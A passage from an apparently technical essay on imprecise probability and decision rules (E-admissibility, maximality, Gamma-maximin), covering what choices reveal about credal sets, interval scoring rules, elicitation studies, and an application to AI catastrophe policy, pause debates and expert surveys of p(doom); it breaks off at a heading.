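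Suppose the person's probability for the first of two states runs from $a$ to $b$ inclusive, and let $x$ be any probability of that state. The difference in expected utility between the chosen option and a rival is linear in $x$, so the chosen option does at least as well as the rival either when $x$ is at or above some minimum or when it is at or below some maximum. (If the rival is better at every $x$, all three rules forbid the choice.) Let $L$ be the highest of these minimums across all rivals, and $U$ the lowest of the maximums. If no rival sets a minimum, $L$ is 0, and if none sets a maximum, $U$ is 1.

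The chosen option is best of all when $x$ is between $L$ and $U$. Under E-admissibility the person's interval must overlap that range, so

$$L \le U, \qquad a \le U, \qquad b \ge L$$

Maximality requires only that, for each rival, the interval contain some value at which the chosen option does at least as well. This means $a \le U$ and $b \ge L$. With two states, the only difference between the rules is that E-admissibility also requires $L \le U$. If $L \le U$, an observer draws the same conclusion about the interval under either rule, and a precise probability would also explain the choice. If $L > U$, E-admissibility rules out the choice, while maximality allows it only if the interval contains both $U$ and $L$.

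Under Gamma-maximin, the choice constrains $a$ and $b$ through the options' lowest expected utilities. An option with higher utility in the first state has its lowest expected utility at $a$, and an option with higher utility in the second state has it at $b$.

On the earlier menu, $f$ pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, $g$ pays the reverse, and $h$ pays 0.4 in both. These are the intervals that fit each choice:

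| Choice | E-admissibility | Maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | $b \ge 0.5$ | $b \ge 0.5$ | $a \ge 0.4$ and $a+b \ge 1$ |
| $g$ | $a \le 0.5$ | $a \le 0.5$ | $b \le 0.6$ and $a+b \le 1$ |
| $h$ | none | $a \le 0.4$ and $b \ge 0.6$ | $a \le 0.4$ and $b \ge 0.6$ |

No prior rationalizes $h$, so nobody who follows E-admissibility chooses it. It matches or beats $f$ only when $x$ is at most 0.4, and $g$ only when $x$ is at least 0.6, so someone who chooses $h$ under maximality must have an interval that contains both 0.4 and 0.6. The same holds under Gamma-maximin, because the lower expectations of $f$ and $g$ are $a$ and $1-b$, and neither may exceed 0.4. Maximality and Gamma-maximin agree about any sure payment, because a rival's lower expectation is no higher than the payment exactly when some probability in the set makes the payment at least as good as the rival.

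Anyone who takes the sure 0.4 under one of these rules has a probability interval at least 0.2 wide. The choice doesn't show which state the person considers more probable, because the interval could run from 0.05 to 0.6 or from 0.4 to 0.95. Every interval that fits contains 0.5, but someone who thought the odds were even would prefer either bet to the sure payment, which is worth 0.1 less at $x = 0.5$.

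Accepting a smaller sure payment would reveal more. If the person accepts a payment $c$ below 0.5, their interval is at least $1-2c$ wide, so accepting 0.3 shows a width of at least 0.4. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, a precise probability of 0.5 explains the choice, so the interval need not have any width.

Taking one of the bets reveals much less under E-admissibility and maximality than under Gamma-maximin. Someone who takes $f$ under Gamma-maximin has an interval that starts at 0.4 or higher and whose midpoint is at least 0.5. Under the other two rules, the interval from 0 to 1 also fits, so they might have no idea which state obtains. If an interval fits a choice under E-admissibility or maximality, every wider interval also fits, so no number of choices can show that a person's beliefs are precise, or even that their interval is narrow.

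The observer has to know which options the person rejects to find out where the interval ends. Someone who follows E-admissibility and rejects $g$ from this menu must have an interval that lies entirely above 0.5. But taking $f$ does not show that they reject $g$, because the rule may permit both.

### One prior per choice

Under E-admissibility, each choice must maximize expected utility under some prior in the set, but different choices may need different priors. Suppose a person chooses $h$ when the only alternative is $f$, and also when the only alternative is $g$. A prior of 0.3 supports the first choice and a prior of 0.7 the second, but no prior supports both. An observer who knows the person follows E-admissibility can conclude that $a \le 0.4$ and $b \ge 0.6$. Under maximality, a single choice of $h$ from the full menu shows the same thing. Two choices can therefore show that $a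 < b$ under E-admissibility, but one choice never can. Sally's two refusals in Elga's example reveal the same interval, and the common choices from Ellsberg's urn similarly show that the set includes probabilities of black both below and above 1/3.

For a longer record with two states, the observer takes the highest $L$ and the lowest $U$ across all the choices. If the highest $L$ is greater than the lowest $U$, the interval must be at least as wide as the difference between them. Otherwise a single precise probability explains the whole record.

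This calculation assumes that the person's beliefs did not change between choices. Choices that all fit one precise probability are weak evidence that the person has such a probability, since someone with a credal set may have coordinated their choices to fit it.

### Inferring further rejections

Rejections allow more inferences, and *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* gives a method for drawing them. The observer starts with a finite record of menus and the options that the person definitely rejects from each. If the person follows E-admissibility, every probability in their set must give each rejected option a lower expected utility than some option they kept. The observer then applies E-admissibility to a new menu, using all the probabilities that meet this condition. This rejects an option only if the person must also reject it, given the record.

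In the paper's example there are three states with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Some of a person's rejections show that $p_1 > p_3$ and that $p_2$ and $p_3$ are both above 0.1. The person also rejects an option that pays $(-1, 2, -2)$ when the alternatives pay $(2, 5, -9)$ and $(0, -2, -1)$. The first alternative is better than the rejected option if $p_3$ is below 0.3, and the second is better if $p_2$ is below 0.2. The observer learns that at least one of these inequalities holds for each probability distribution in the person's set, but not which one.

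The person now faces a new menu:

| Option | Payoffs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $(1, -3, 1)$ | $1 - 4p_2$ |
| $w_2$ | $(1, 1, -2)$ | $1 - 3p_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |

For $w_3$ to be best, $p_2$ would have to be at least 1/4 and $p_3$ at least 1/3, which the record excludes. The person must therefore reject $w_3$, while the record leaves both $w_1$ and $w_2$ open. (The paper's last line prints $w_3$ in place of $w_2$.) Neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$ beats $w_3$ at every remaining probability, so comparing options in pairs would not have ruled out $w_3$.

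The remaining probabilities do not form a convex set, because of the "or" in the second rejection. Levi, who requires convexity, would say the person's set is some convex part of this region. The record doesn't determine which part, but the person must reject $w_3$ because no probability in the region supports it.

If no probability remains, the record is inconsistent with E-admissibility. The computation uses linear programs like those in the test for a rationalizing prior. It uses a separate program for each way of matching every rejected option to a better one that the person kept. With ten rejected options and three possible matches for each, testing one new option could take $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ programs.

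Finding out which options someone rejected is the harder practical problem. A person who follows E-admissibility might have been willing to take several of the options, so the observer generally has to ask which ones they rejected.

### Sets that a rule cannot tell apart

An observer who knew every option a person permits on every possible menu might still be unable to identify the person's credal set. Schervish and colleagues show how this depends on the decision rule, using credal sets that lack part of their boundary.

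Gamma-maximin choices reveal the least about the set of probabilities, and no menu of options can make them show whether the set contains its boundary. Suppose the probability of the first state ranges from 0.4 to 0.75 and only $f$ and $h$ are available. If the interval excludes 0.4, $f$ has higher expected utility than $h$ throughout, so E-admissibility and maximality reject $h$. If it includes 0.4, the options tie there, and both rules permit $h$. Under Gamma-maximin, $f$ and $h$ tie in both cases, because the greatest lower bound of $f$'s expected utility is 0.4 whether or not the interval includes that point.

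We need three states to separate E-admissibility from maximality. Consider all probabilities with $p_1 \le 1/3$ and $p_2 \le 2p_1$. They form a triangle, and the points where $p_2 = 2p_1$ form one edge, from $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(1/3, 2/3, 0)$. Let $D$ be the point $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$ on this edge. (The paper misprints its second coordinate as 0.2.) Suppose we remove $D$ and the part of the edge between $D$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, including that corner. The remaining set is convex, and adding $D$ back keeps it convex. Could any choice show whether the person's set contains $D$?

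The menu has a sure payment of 0.2, a bet that pays 1 in the first state and 0 otherwise, and an option $k$ that pays $(-1.8, 1.2, 0.2)$. The expected utility of $k$ is $0.2 - 2p_1 + p_2$, so $k$ does at least as well as the sure payment only if $p_2 \ge 2p_1$. Within the triangle, this holds only on the edge, where $k$ does at least as well as the bet only if $p_1 \le 0.2$. The points that meet both conditions are exactly the ones we removed. So $k$ is E-admissible if the set contains $D$, where all three options have expected utility 0.2, but not otherwise.

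Maximality permits $k$ with either set, because $k$ ties with the sure payment at $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$ and is better than the bet at $(0.1, 0.15, 0.75)$. No other menu would distinguish the sets under maximality, because a comparison between two options divides the probabilities along a straight line. Any such line that passes through $D$ and has the whole set on one side runs along the edge, which also contains points that belong to both sets.

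The example also shows why the earlier argument from mixtures needs a closed set. When $D$ is missing, $k$ is not best under any probability in the set, yet no mixture of the sure payment and the bet beats it under all of them. Maximality can therefore permit such an option even when every mixture is on the menu.

The result matters more for theory than for measuring beliefs. If $k$ pays slightly more than 1.2 in the second state, E-admissibility permits it with either set, and if it pays slightly less, E-admissibility rejects it with either. An experiment with any error in the payoffs therefore could not distinguish the two sets. But the example does establish that E-admissibility involves more than comparisons between pairs, even when all mixtures are available.

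### Scoring interval forecasts

An observer could ask for the interval and reward honesty instead of inferring it from choices. This works well for precise probabilities. Under the *Brier score*, a forecaster who announces a probability $r$ for an event receives a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it does not. Someone whose probability is $x$ minimizes their expected penalty only by announcing $x$. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

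Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane look for a similar score for intervals in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011). One idea is to score the upper end of the announced interval if the event happens and the lower end if it does not. But then anyone can avoid all penalties by announcing the interval from 0 to 1. Adding the interval's width to the penalty punishes wide intervals too heavily. The forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 then gets a penalty of $1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16$ whatever happens, while a precise forecast of 0.5 gets only 1/4.

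They prove that no continuous score consisting of a single number is strictly proper for intervals. A graph makes the difficulty clear. Each forecast of an event has two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it does not. Plot one against the other, and the precise forecasts form an unbroken curve. If the point for an interval forecast lies above the curve, some precise forecast has a lower penalty in both cases, so nobody has a reason to announce the interval. If the point lies on or below the curve, the interval forecast does at least as well in both cases as some precise forecast, and someone who holds that precise probability has no strict reason to announce it. (Points beyond the ends of the curve cause similar trouble.)

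Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of this theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. They argue he can't keep both claims. A defender of credal sets can give up the claim about accuracy and justify the sets by the evidence instead, which is how Levi argues for them.

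Seidenfeld and colleagues do find a way to elicit intervals from someone who uses Gamma-maximin, by scoring the two ends separately. For the lower end $r$, the penalty is $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1 + r^2$ if it does not. If the event has probability $x$, the expected penalty is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rx$$

Because of the extra 1, the forecaster does worse if the event doesn't happen, so the worst probability in their interval is the lowest one, $a$. Announcing $r = a$ minimizes the expected penalty at that probability. A mirror-image score elicits the upper end, $b$.

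Adding the two scores would give some forecasters a reason to misreport. A forecaster who knows nothing about the event would incur a penalty of 2 for the honest interval from 0 to 1, but only 1.5 for announcing exactly 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use the second score only to break ties on the first. This elicits the true interval from a forecaster who uses Gamma-maximin, either alone or, as in one version of Levi's theory, after E-admissibility. It doesn't work under E-admissibility alone, because the score for the lower end permits any announcement from $a$ to $b$.

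A payment in money can't reproduce this order of priority, because it is a single number. Tossing a fair coin to choose the score doesn't solve the problem either. The forecaster's average penalty is then half the sum of the two scores, whether or not the event happens, and 0.5 again looks better than the honest answer.

### Recent methods of elicitation

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar impossibility result, then change the setting so that the forecaster reports a credal set to a decision-maker who will act on it. The decision-maker randomly picks a way to average the probability functions in the set, takes the best action under that average, and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting utility. If every way of averaging could be picked, and each probability function has a unique best action, then only an honest report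 maximizes the forecaster's expected reward.

This scheme works because Singh and colleagues assume that the forecaster judges the reward using whichever average the decision-maker draws, and so acts on each draw like someone with a precise probability. People who suspend judgment because no weighting seems justified may refuse to judge the reward this way. The method also reveals a set only up to convexity, since Singh and colleagues count two reports as equivalent if they become the same once all averages of their probabilities are added.

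In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) write that the scheme remains mainly theoretical and lacks a fully operational protocol. Their own procedure measures how much precision a person would give up for accuracy, which is a matter of taste, not belief.

In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2026), Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill return to choices and find a way to separate beliefs from caution. They consider people who value a bet by a weighted average of its lower and upper expectations, with weight $\alpha$ on the lower one. Gamma-maximin is the case where $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose someone considers a bet on an event exactly as good as a known 0.66 chance of the same prize, and a bet against the event exactly as good as a known 0.26 chance. Several intervals fit these answers:

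| Weight on the lower expectation | Interval for the event |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The answers fix the midpoint at 0.7, but the width depends on $\alpha$. An observer who wrongly assumed Gamma-maximin could underestimate it fivefold.

Their solution is to compare the event with an urn whose contents are only partly known. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 50 red and at least 10 blue, and the other 40 are an unknown mix of red and blue. A person whose interval for the event is 0.5 to 0.9 is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. This holds for every $\alpha$, because the same weight applies to both sides of each comparison. Unless $\alpha$ is 0.5, no other urn produces both indifferences.

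Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the method on 233 students, and all but three had an average interval width above zero. In one experiment the event was drawing a green chip from a bag, and subjects knew only the results of some earlier draws. When half of those draws had been green, the median width was 0.64 after 4 draws, 0.48 after 20 and 0.10 after 100. Subjects who stated an interval directly gave a median width of 0.50 after 100 draws, so asking people directly may exaggerate how imprecise their beliefs are when they have plenty of evidence.

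In another experiment, on winter temperatures in Paris, the median $\alpha$ was 0.80. A typical subject was therefore cautious, but less so than Gamma-maximin requires.

The method has two limits for comparing the rules. It relies on indifference, but someone who follows maximality or E-admissibility may be willing to take either bet across a wide range of urns without considering the two bets equally good. It also pays subjects for one choice drawn at random, which again lets them hedge. Abdellaoui and colleagues calculate that a subject who exploited this fully would always report 0, 1 or the whole interval between them. No subject gave such reports for every event, and only one did for more than half of the events.

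### Does every act imply odds?

Some people think imprecise beliefs are unnecessary because a person has to choose something, and whatever they choose reveals the probability they are implicitly using. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* considers this objection.

If the claim is about every possible choice, the sure 0.4 is a counterexample. No probability makes it the best option on the menu with $f$ and $g$, so someone who takes it cannot be maximizing expected utility with an unstated probability. The objector can call the choice irrational, but then the claim is about what people ought to choose rather than what we can infer from their choices.

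The claim is more plausible for someone who takes $f$, because there are odds that would make this choice best. Here DiGiovanni argues that other reasons, such as a moral duty, can settle a choice between permissible options. On this account, a person's degrees of belief are the weights they give to possibilities when they deliberate. These need not match the betting odds they would accept, or a probability function fitted to their behaviour afterwards. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility under some probability function, but DiGiovanni points out that this function need not describe their beliefs.

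Even if the reply is right, an observer can still learn something from the choice. If the person follows E-admissibility or maximality and takes $f$ out of duty, their interval must still reach 0.5, because otherwise the rule would not have permitted $f$. The inference fails only if the duty was strong enough to override the rule, or if it changed the utilities the observer took as given.

A long series of choices makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose someone chooses between $f$ and various sure payments, and takes $f$ whenever the payment is below 0.55. They treat $g$ the same way, with a threshold of 0.45. If their interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7, both rules permit all these choices, but the person behaves exactly as if their probability for the first state were 0.55. Anyone who thinks a probability is just a summary of how a person is disposed to choose will say that the person believes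 the first state has probability 0.55. DiGiovanni can deny this only by treating beliefs as distinct from the choices they guide. If the person chooses this consistently on every menu, we cannot tell from their choices which view is right.

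## What choices about AI reveal about the probability of catastrophe

People often conclude that a company's leaders think an AI catastrophe is improbable if the company keeps building more powerful systems, and that a government takes the danger seriously if it tries to slow development. A small decision problem shows how far these conclusions depend on the payoffs and the choice rule. The payoffs here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

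### Continuing, slowing and halting

A government can let AI development continue on its present course, slow it or halt it. The present course would end in catastrophe in the dangerous state but not in the safe state. Let $p$ be the probability of the dangerous state, and suppose the government's credal set contains every value of $p$ from 0.02 to 0.6.

| Option | Safe state | Dangerous state | Expected utility | At 0.02 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 |
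|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | $100 - 100p$ | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| Slow | 80 | 25 | $80 - 55p$ | 78.9 | 58 | 47 |
| Halt | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Continuing is best if $p$ is below 0.4, and halting is best if it is above 0.4. Slowing is never best, so E-admissibility rules it out whatever the interval is. Slowing does at least as well as halting only if $p$ is at most 0.364, and at least as well as continuing only if $p$ is at least 0.444. Maximality permits slowing here because the interval contains both values.

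Gamma-maximin requires halting. No option has a higher payoff if AI is dangerous than if it is safe, so the rule evaluates them all at the top of the interval and selects the same option as expected utility with $p = 0.6$.

If the government's interval runs from $a$ to $b$, its choice reveals the following:

| Choice | E-admissibility | Maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $a \le 0.4$ | $a \le 0.4$ | $b \le 0.4$ |
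| Slow | none | $a \le 0.364$ and $b \ge 0.444$ | none |
| Halt | $b \ge 0.4$ | $b \ge 0.4$ | $b \ge 0.4$ |

If a government follows maximality alone and slows development, its interval for the probability of catastrophe must extend from 0.364 or lower to 0.444 or higher. It could run from 0.02 to 0.6 or only from 0.36 to 0.45. Continuing is more informative under Gamma-maximin, because it shows that the government has ruled out every probability above 0.4. Under E-admissibility or maximality, a government that continues may still include 0.9 in its interval.

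Two of the rules forbid slowing, the obvious compromise, because a coin flip between continuing and halting beats it at every $p$ in the interval. The coin flip has an expected payoff of 80 in the safe state, the same as slowing, and 30 in the dangerous state, which is 5 more than slowing. A lottery with a 55% chance of continuing and a 45% chance of halting is better than slowing by 2 whatever $p$ is.

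But a government could hardly settle its AI policy by lottery, and would find it even harder to stand by the result. Without the lottery, there is a case for slowing. Its expected utility is never more than 19.1 below that of the best option, compared with 20 for continuing and 38 for halting, so the regret rule described earlier selects it. The margin is small, though. If the interval ended at 0.5 instead of 0.6, continuing would fall short by at most 10, and the rule would select continuing instead.

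### How the payoffs change the inference

The conclusion that a government that slows must have a wide interval depends on the table's payoff of 25 for slowing in the dangerous state. If that payoff were 35, slowing would be best for any $p$ from 0.364 to 0.444, and a government with a precise probability of 0.4 would choose it. Slowing becomes the best option for some $p$ once the payoff exceeds 30. An observer who doesn't know whether the payoff is above or below 30 cannot tell whether the government has a credal set or a single probability.

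The value of the catastrophe matters even more. Let $C$ be the payoff of continuing in the safe state, $H$ the payoff of halting, and $D$ the payoff of a catastrophe. Continuing is at least as good as halting if $p$ is no greater than

$$p^* = \frac{C - H}{C - D}$$

With the original payoffs, $p^*$ is 40/100, or 0.4. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might put $D$ at −10,000 instead of 0. Then $p^*$ is 40/10,100, and continuing is best only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.004.

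The payoff for slowing may also have to change, because it may include some chance of catastrophe. The original 25 could, for example, represent a 31.25% chance of preventing the catastrophe and so keeping 80. If catastrophe has a payoff of −10,000, the same chance makes slowing worth −6,850 in the dangerous state, and slowing is still never best. If slowing guaranteed 25 instead, it would be the best option for any $p$ from about 0.002 to 0.364.

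If slowing only sometimes prevents the catastrophe, all three rules require halting for the whole interval from 0.02 to 0.6 once a catastrophe is valued below −1,900. A person with these values therefore doesn't need to choose between the rules. An observer will find it harder to infer a person's probability of catastrophe from their choice. Someone who continues may think catastrophe very improbable, care less about it than the observer does, or think that halting would deprive the world of a great deal.

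### A shelter as well

Now suppose the government can also build a shelter, which costs 10 in either state and saves 20 in a catastrophe. If development continues, the shelter changes the payoffs from 100 and 0 to 90 and 10. It is worth building if $p$ is at least 0.5.

Continuing and building the shelter are each E-admissible when treated as separate decisions. If the choice is between continuing, slowing and halting, continuing is best at any $p$ up to 0.4. If development will continue anyway and the only choice is whether to build the shelter, building it is best at any $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6.

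The two together, as a single plan, have expected utility $90 - 80p$. This plan is at least as good as halting only if $p$ is at most 0.375, and at least as good as continuing without a shelter only if $p$ is at least 0.5. No value of $p$ meets both conditions, so the plan is not E-admissible when halting is available. A lottery with a four in five chance of continuing and a one in five chance of halting has an expected payoff of 92 in the safe state and 12 in the dangerous one, which is better than the joint plan in both states.

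As with Elga's two bets, no single prior supports both choices. If a government using E-admissibility chose not to halt and later built the shelter, an observer could conclude that its interval contains both 0.4 and 0.5. Gamma-maximin would never lead to this pair of choices, because it permits continuing only if the whole interval is at or below 0.4, where the shelter is not worth its cost.

The observer has to be sure that the same decision-maker faced both choices. A citizen who builds a private shelter while the government lets AI development continue had no power to halt it, so a precise probability of catastrophe of 0.5 or more is enough to explain building the shelter.

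### Supporting or opposing a pause

The first menu assumes that halting is safe, but a real pause could make things worse. *Should you go with your best guess?* uses the question of whether to pause to illustrate suspended judgment. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and institutions time to prepare. It might also come while the most advanced models are still too different from the dangerous ones for research on them to help much. During the pause, computing power and better algorithms could accumulate, allowing a sudden advance afterwards. And if only the careful developers obeyed, the careless ones would gain time.

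Let $r$ be the probability that a pause would lower the risk, and suppose it lies anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, the interval from the earlier debate over maximality. Supporting a pause has utility 1 if the pause would lower the risk and −1 if the pause would raise it. Opposing a pause reverses these values. Abstaining has utility −0.02 in either case, perhaps because the person loses a little influence.

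| Option | At 0.45 | At 0.50 | At 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | −0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Oppose | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Abstain | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Gamma-maximin requires abstaining, because its lower expectation, −0.02, is the highest of the three. Maximality permits abstaining, since it is better than supporting a pause if $r$ is below 0.49 and better than opposing one if $r$ is above 0.51. E-admissibility rules out abstaining because, whatever $r$ is, one of the other two options is worth at least 0.

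If the person measures security by the lowest expected utility, Levi's second stage then selects supporting the pause, because the lowest expected utility is −0.10 for supporting and −0.30 for opposing. But this depends on the tiny utility penalty for abstaining. Without that penalty, abstaining would tie for best at $r = 0.5$ and so be E-admissible, and the second stage would select it.

Someone who abstains under maximality or Gamma-maximin has an interval that contains 0.49 and 0.51. This shows only that the interval is at least 0.02 wide, far less than the 0.2 assumed here. Giving up more to abstain would show more, because someone who gives up $c$ must have an interval at least $c$ wide. But with the interval from 0.45 to 0.65, nobody who follows these rules would give up more than 0.1, because supporting the pause would then be better at every probability in the interval.

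DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter in favour of a pause grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If this moved the interval to 0.46–0.66, maximality would still permit all three options. Research may not help either, because the answer may still depend on intractable questions about a pause even after someone resolves the tractable ones.

A politician might abstain just to avoid a quarrel. If avoiding it is worth 0.02 or more, a precise probability of 0.5 explains the abstention, so abstaining doesn't show that the politician's probability is imprecise.

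### What surveys measure

Choices reveal little about the probability people assign to catastrophe. Researchers have also repeatedly asked people for their probabilities directly, but they have asked about different events. Insiders call their estimate "p(doom)", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters.

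In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that the result was fairly robust to wording: three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5%, and the other had 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar question put to the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to come, and the question had an added phrase about AI advancing unimpeded, so the gap doesn't measure how opinion has changed since 2023.

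Two newer surveys of experts cover less extreme outcomes. Between May and June 2026, researchers asked a panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than \$100 billion.

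Language models have also answered the researchers' question. Kauk (2026) put it to 241 of them in November 2026 for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
| Harvard audience (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Much the same | Median between 40% and 60% |
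| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| 272 experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, \$100 billion in losses or similar, by 2030 | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 241 language models (Kauk) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The expert panel's median probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, and experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing one by the same year. Someone could consistently give all of these answers because the events differ so much in severity.

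None of them is the $p$ of the first menu either, which is the probability that the *present course* would end in catastrophe. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene in time may give catastrophe a low probability and still think that the present course would very probably end in one. The panel's two scenarios are closer to what the menu requires, but they describe only how far AI gets by 2030, and a policy of slowing development might have other effects.

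### Why disagreement among experts is not a credal set

A credal set represents one person's belief, so the researchers' range from 0% to 70% should not be taken as the credal set for AI catastrophe. Each researcher may have had a precise probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates that include 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Their disagreement doesn't show that either of them has suspended judgment.

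Even a very uncertain forecaster can have a single, precise probability function. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the uncertainty of individual experts and the disagreement between them each account for about half of the variation in forecasts. On the same panel, the median expert in 2026 gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. All three figures fit a single probability distribution over dates.

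Stated ranges are ambiguous for a similar reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He might regard every probability in that range as permissible, or he might have a best guess of about 17% that he doesn't trust to the nearest percentage point. DiGiovanni distinguishes these two states of mind, and a credal set represents only the first.

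The language models also gave intervals of a kind that Levi would reject. Kauk asked each model for a probability and for bounds that it was 90% confident contained the probability, which treats the probability as an unknown quantity that one could be right or wrong about. The models' agreement does not support a narrow set of probabilities either. They learned from overlapping texts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so they may largely be repeating what people have published.

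A reader of the surveys could reasonably form a belief in several ways. Averaging the researchers' answers gives a precise probability of 16.2%, while treating each answer as permissible gives a very wide set of probabilities. Using the wide set still involves a judgment about the experts' reliability, which the spread of answers doesn't settle. The Harvard audience illustrates the risk of skipping that judgment, because a set built from whoever replied depends on who was surveyed.

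A committee is a partial exception. If it prefers one policy to another only when every member's probability favours the first, the committee as a whole follows maximality. Its credal set then consists of its members' probabilities, although each member has a single probability rather than a set.

Even if the survey figures applied to the first menu, the right choice would also depend on the payoffs. With the original payoffs and an interval from 5% to 10%, continuing is the best option at every probability in the interval, so all three rules require it. With an interval from 0% to 70%, the rules give different answers, as before. If the payoff for catastrophe is −10,000, halting is better than continuing even at 2%, the panel's lowest figure for 2100.

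An earlier experiment brought together forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12% (Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). With the original payoffs, both groups should continue, even though the concerned group's probability is more than 160 times the sceptics'. If the payoff for catastrophe is −10,000, the concerned group should halt and the sceptics should continue.

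### Maximin when the probability is unknown

Some people think we cannot give even a rough interval for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If every value from 0 to 1 is permissible, Gamma-maximin becomes ordinary maximin. On the first menu, the worst payoffs are 0 for continuing, 25 for slowing and 60 for halting, so maximin requires halting.

The usual defence of maximin for such cases comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule suitable only in special circumstances. It works best when reliable probabilities are unavailable, when the chooser cares little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and when the other options could turn out intolerably badly. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle that counts only realistic threats. He compares an option that will either pay \$100 or get you shot with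 one that will either pay \$50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how probable the outcomes are, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for another \$50.

The argument for strict precautions against AI has the same form. An AI catastrophe could be intolerable and nobody can say how probable it is, so governments should choose the policy with the least bad worst case.

Critics answer that Rawls's second condition rarely holds. If precautions required us to give up almost nothing, we would hardly need a theory to recommend them. Halting AI could mean giving up large gains in health and wealth, and on the first menu it means giving up 40 in the safe state. Someone who cares about that loss needs a further reason to ignore it before they can use Rawls's argument.

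Economists also objected to Rawls's use of maximin to choose principles of justice. Richard Musgrave argued in 1974 that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin, since others would accept a slightly lower minimum in return for a large enough gain. The reply is that risk-averse people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and the people choosing Rawls's principles have no probabilities to use. This reply works only under complete ignorance. If we know that $p$ is between 0.0002 and 0.0005, ordinary maximin still requires halting, although continuing is worth more than 99 at every probability in that range. Gamma-maximin avoids this mistake by using the bounds, and requires continuing.

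Savage and Milton Friedman would reject the starting point, because they thought we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. The political theorist Jon Elster doubts that such probabilities are always worth using, and gives the example of whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. An expert could give a number if pressed, but nobody would act on it.

A society may face many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and if it spends heavily to prevent each one, it may have nothing left for less extreme harms that are almost certain to happen. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as a suitable case for maximin, and Elster offered nuclear power. Both examples now look weaker than they did, so we should be careful about using the maximin argument for a new technology.

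Maximin also depends on how we describe the options. Halting is safe in both states on the first menu, but on the pause menu, supporting and opposing a pause can each be worth −1, so maximin selects abstaining. A person who thinks a pause might backfire therefore cannot argue for a pause from maximin alone.

A more moderate view is that maximin makes sense when the worst cases differ enormously and the precaution gives up little by comparison. This seems to fit the case where catastrophe is valued at −10,000, since halting gives up 40 in the safe state and gains 10,060 in the dangerous one. But expected utility already favours halting whenever the probability of the dangerous state is above 0.004. The argument for maximin therefore matters only to someone who thinks the probability might be even lower, and that person may doubt whether the threat is realistic in Gardiner's sense.

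### The White House accord

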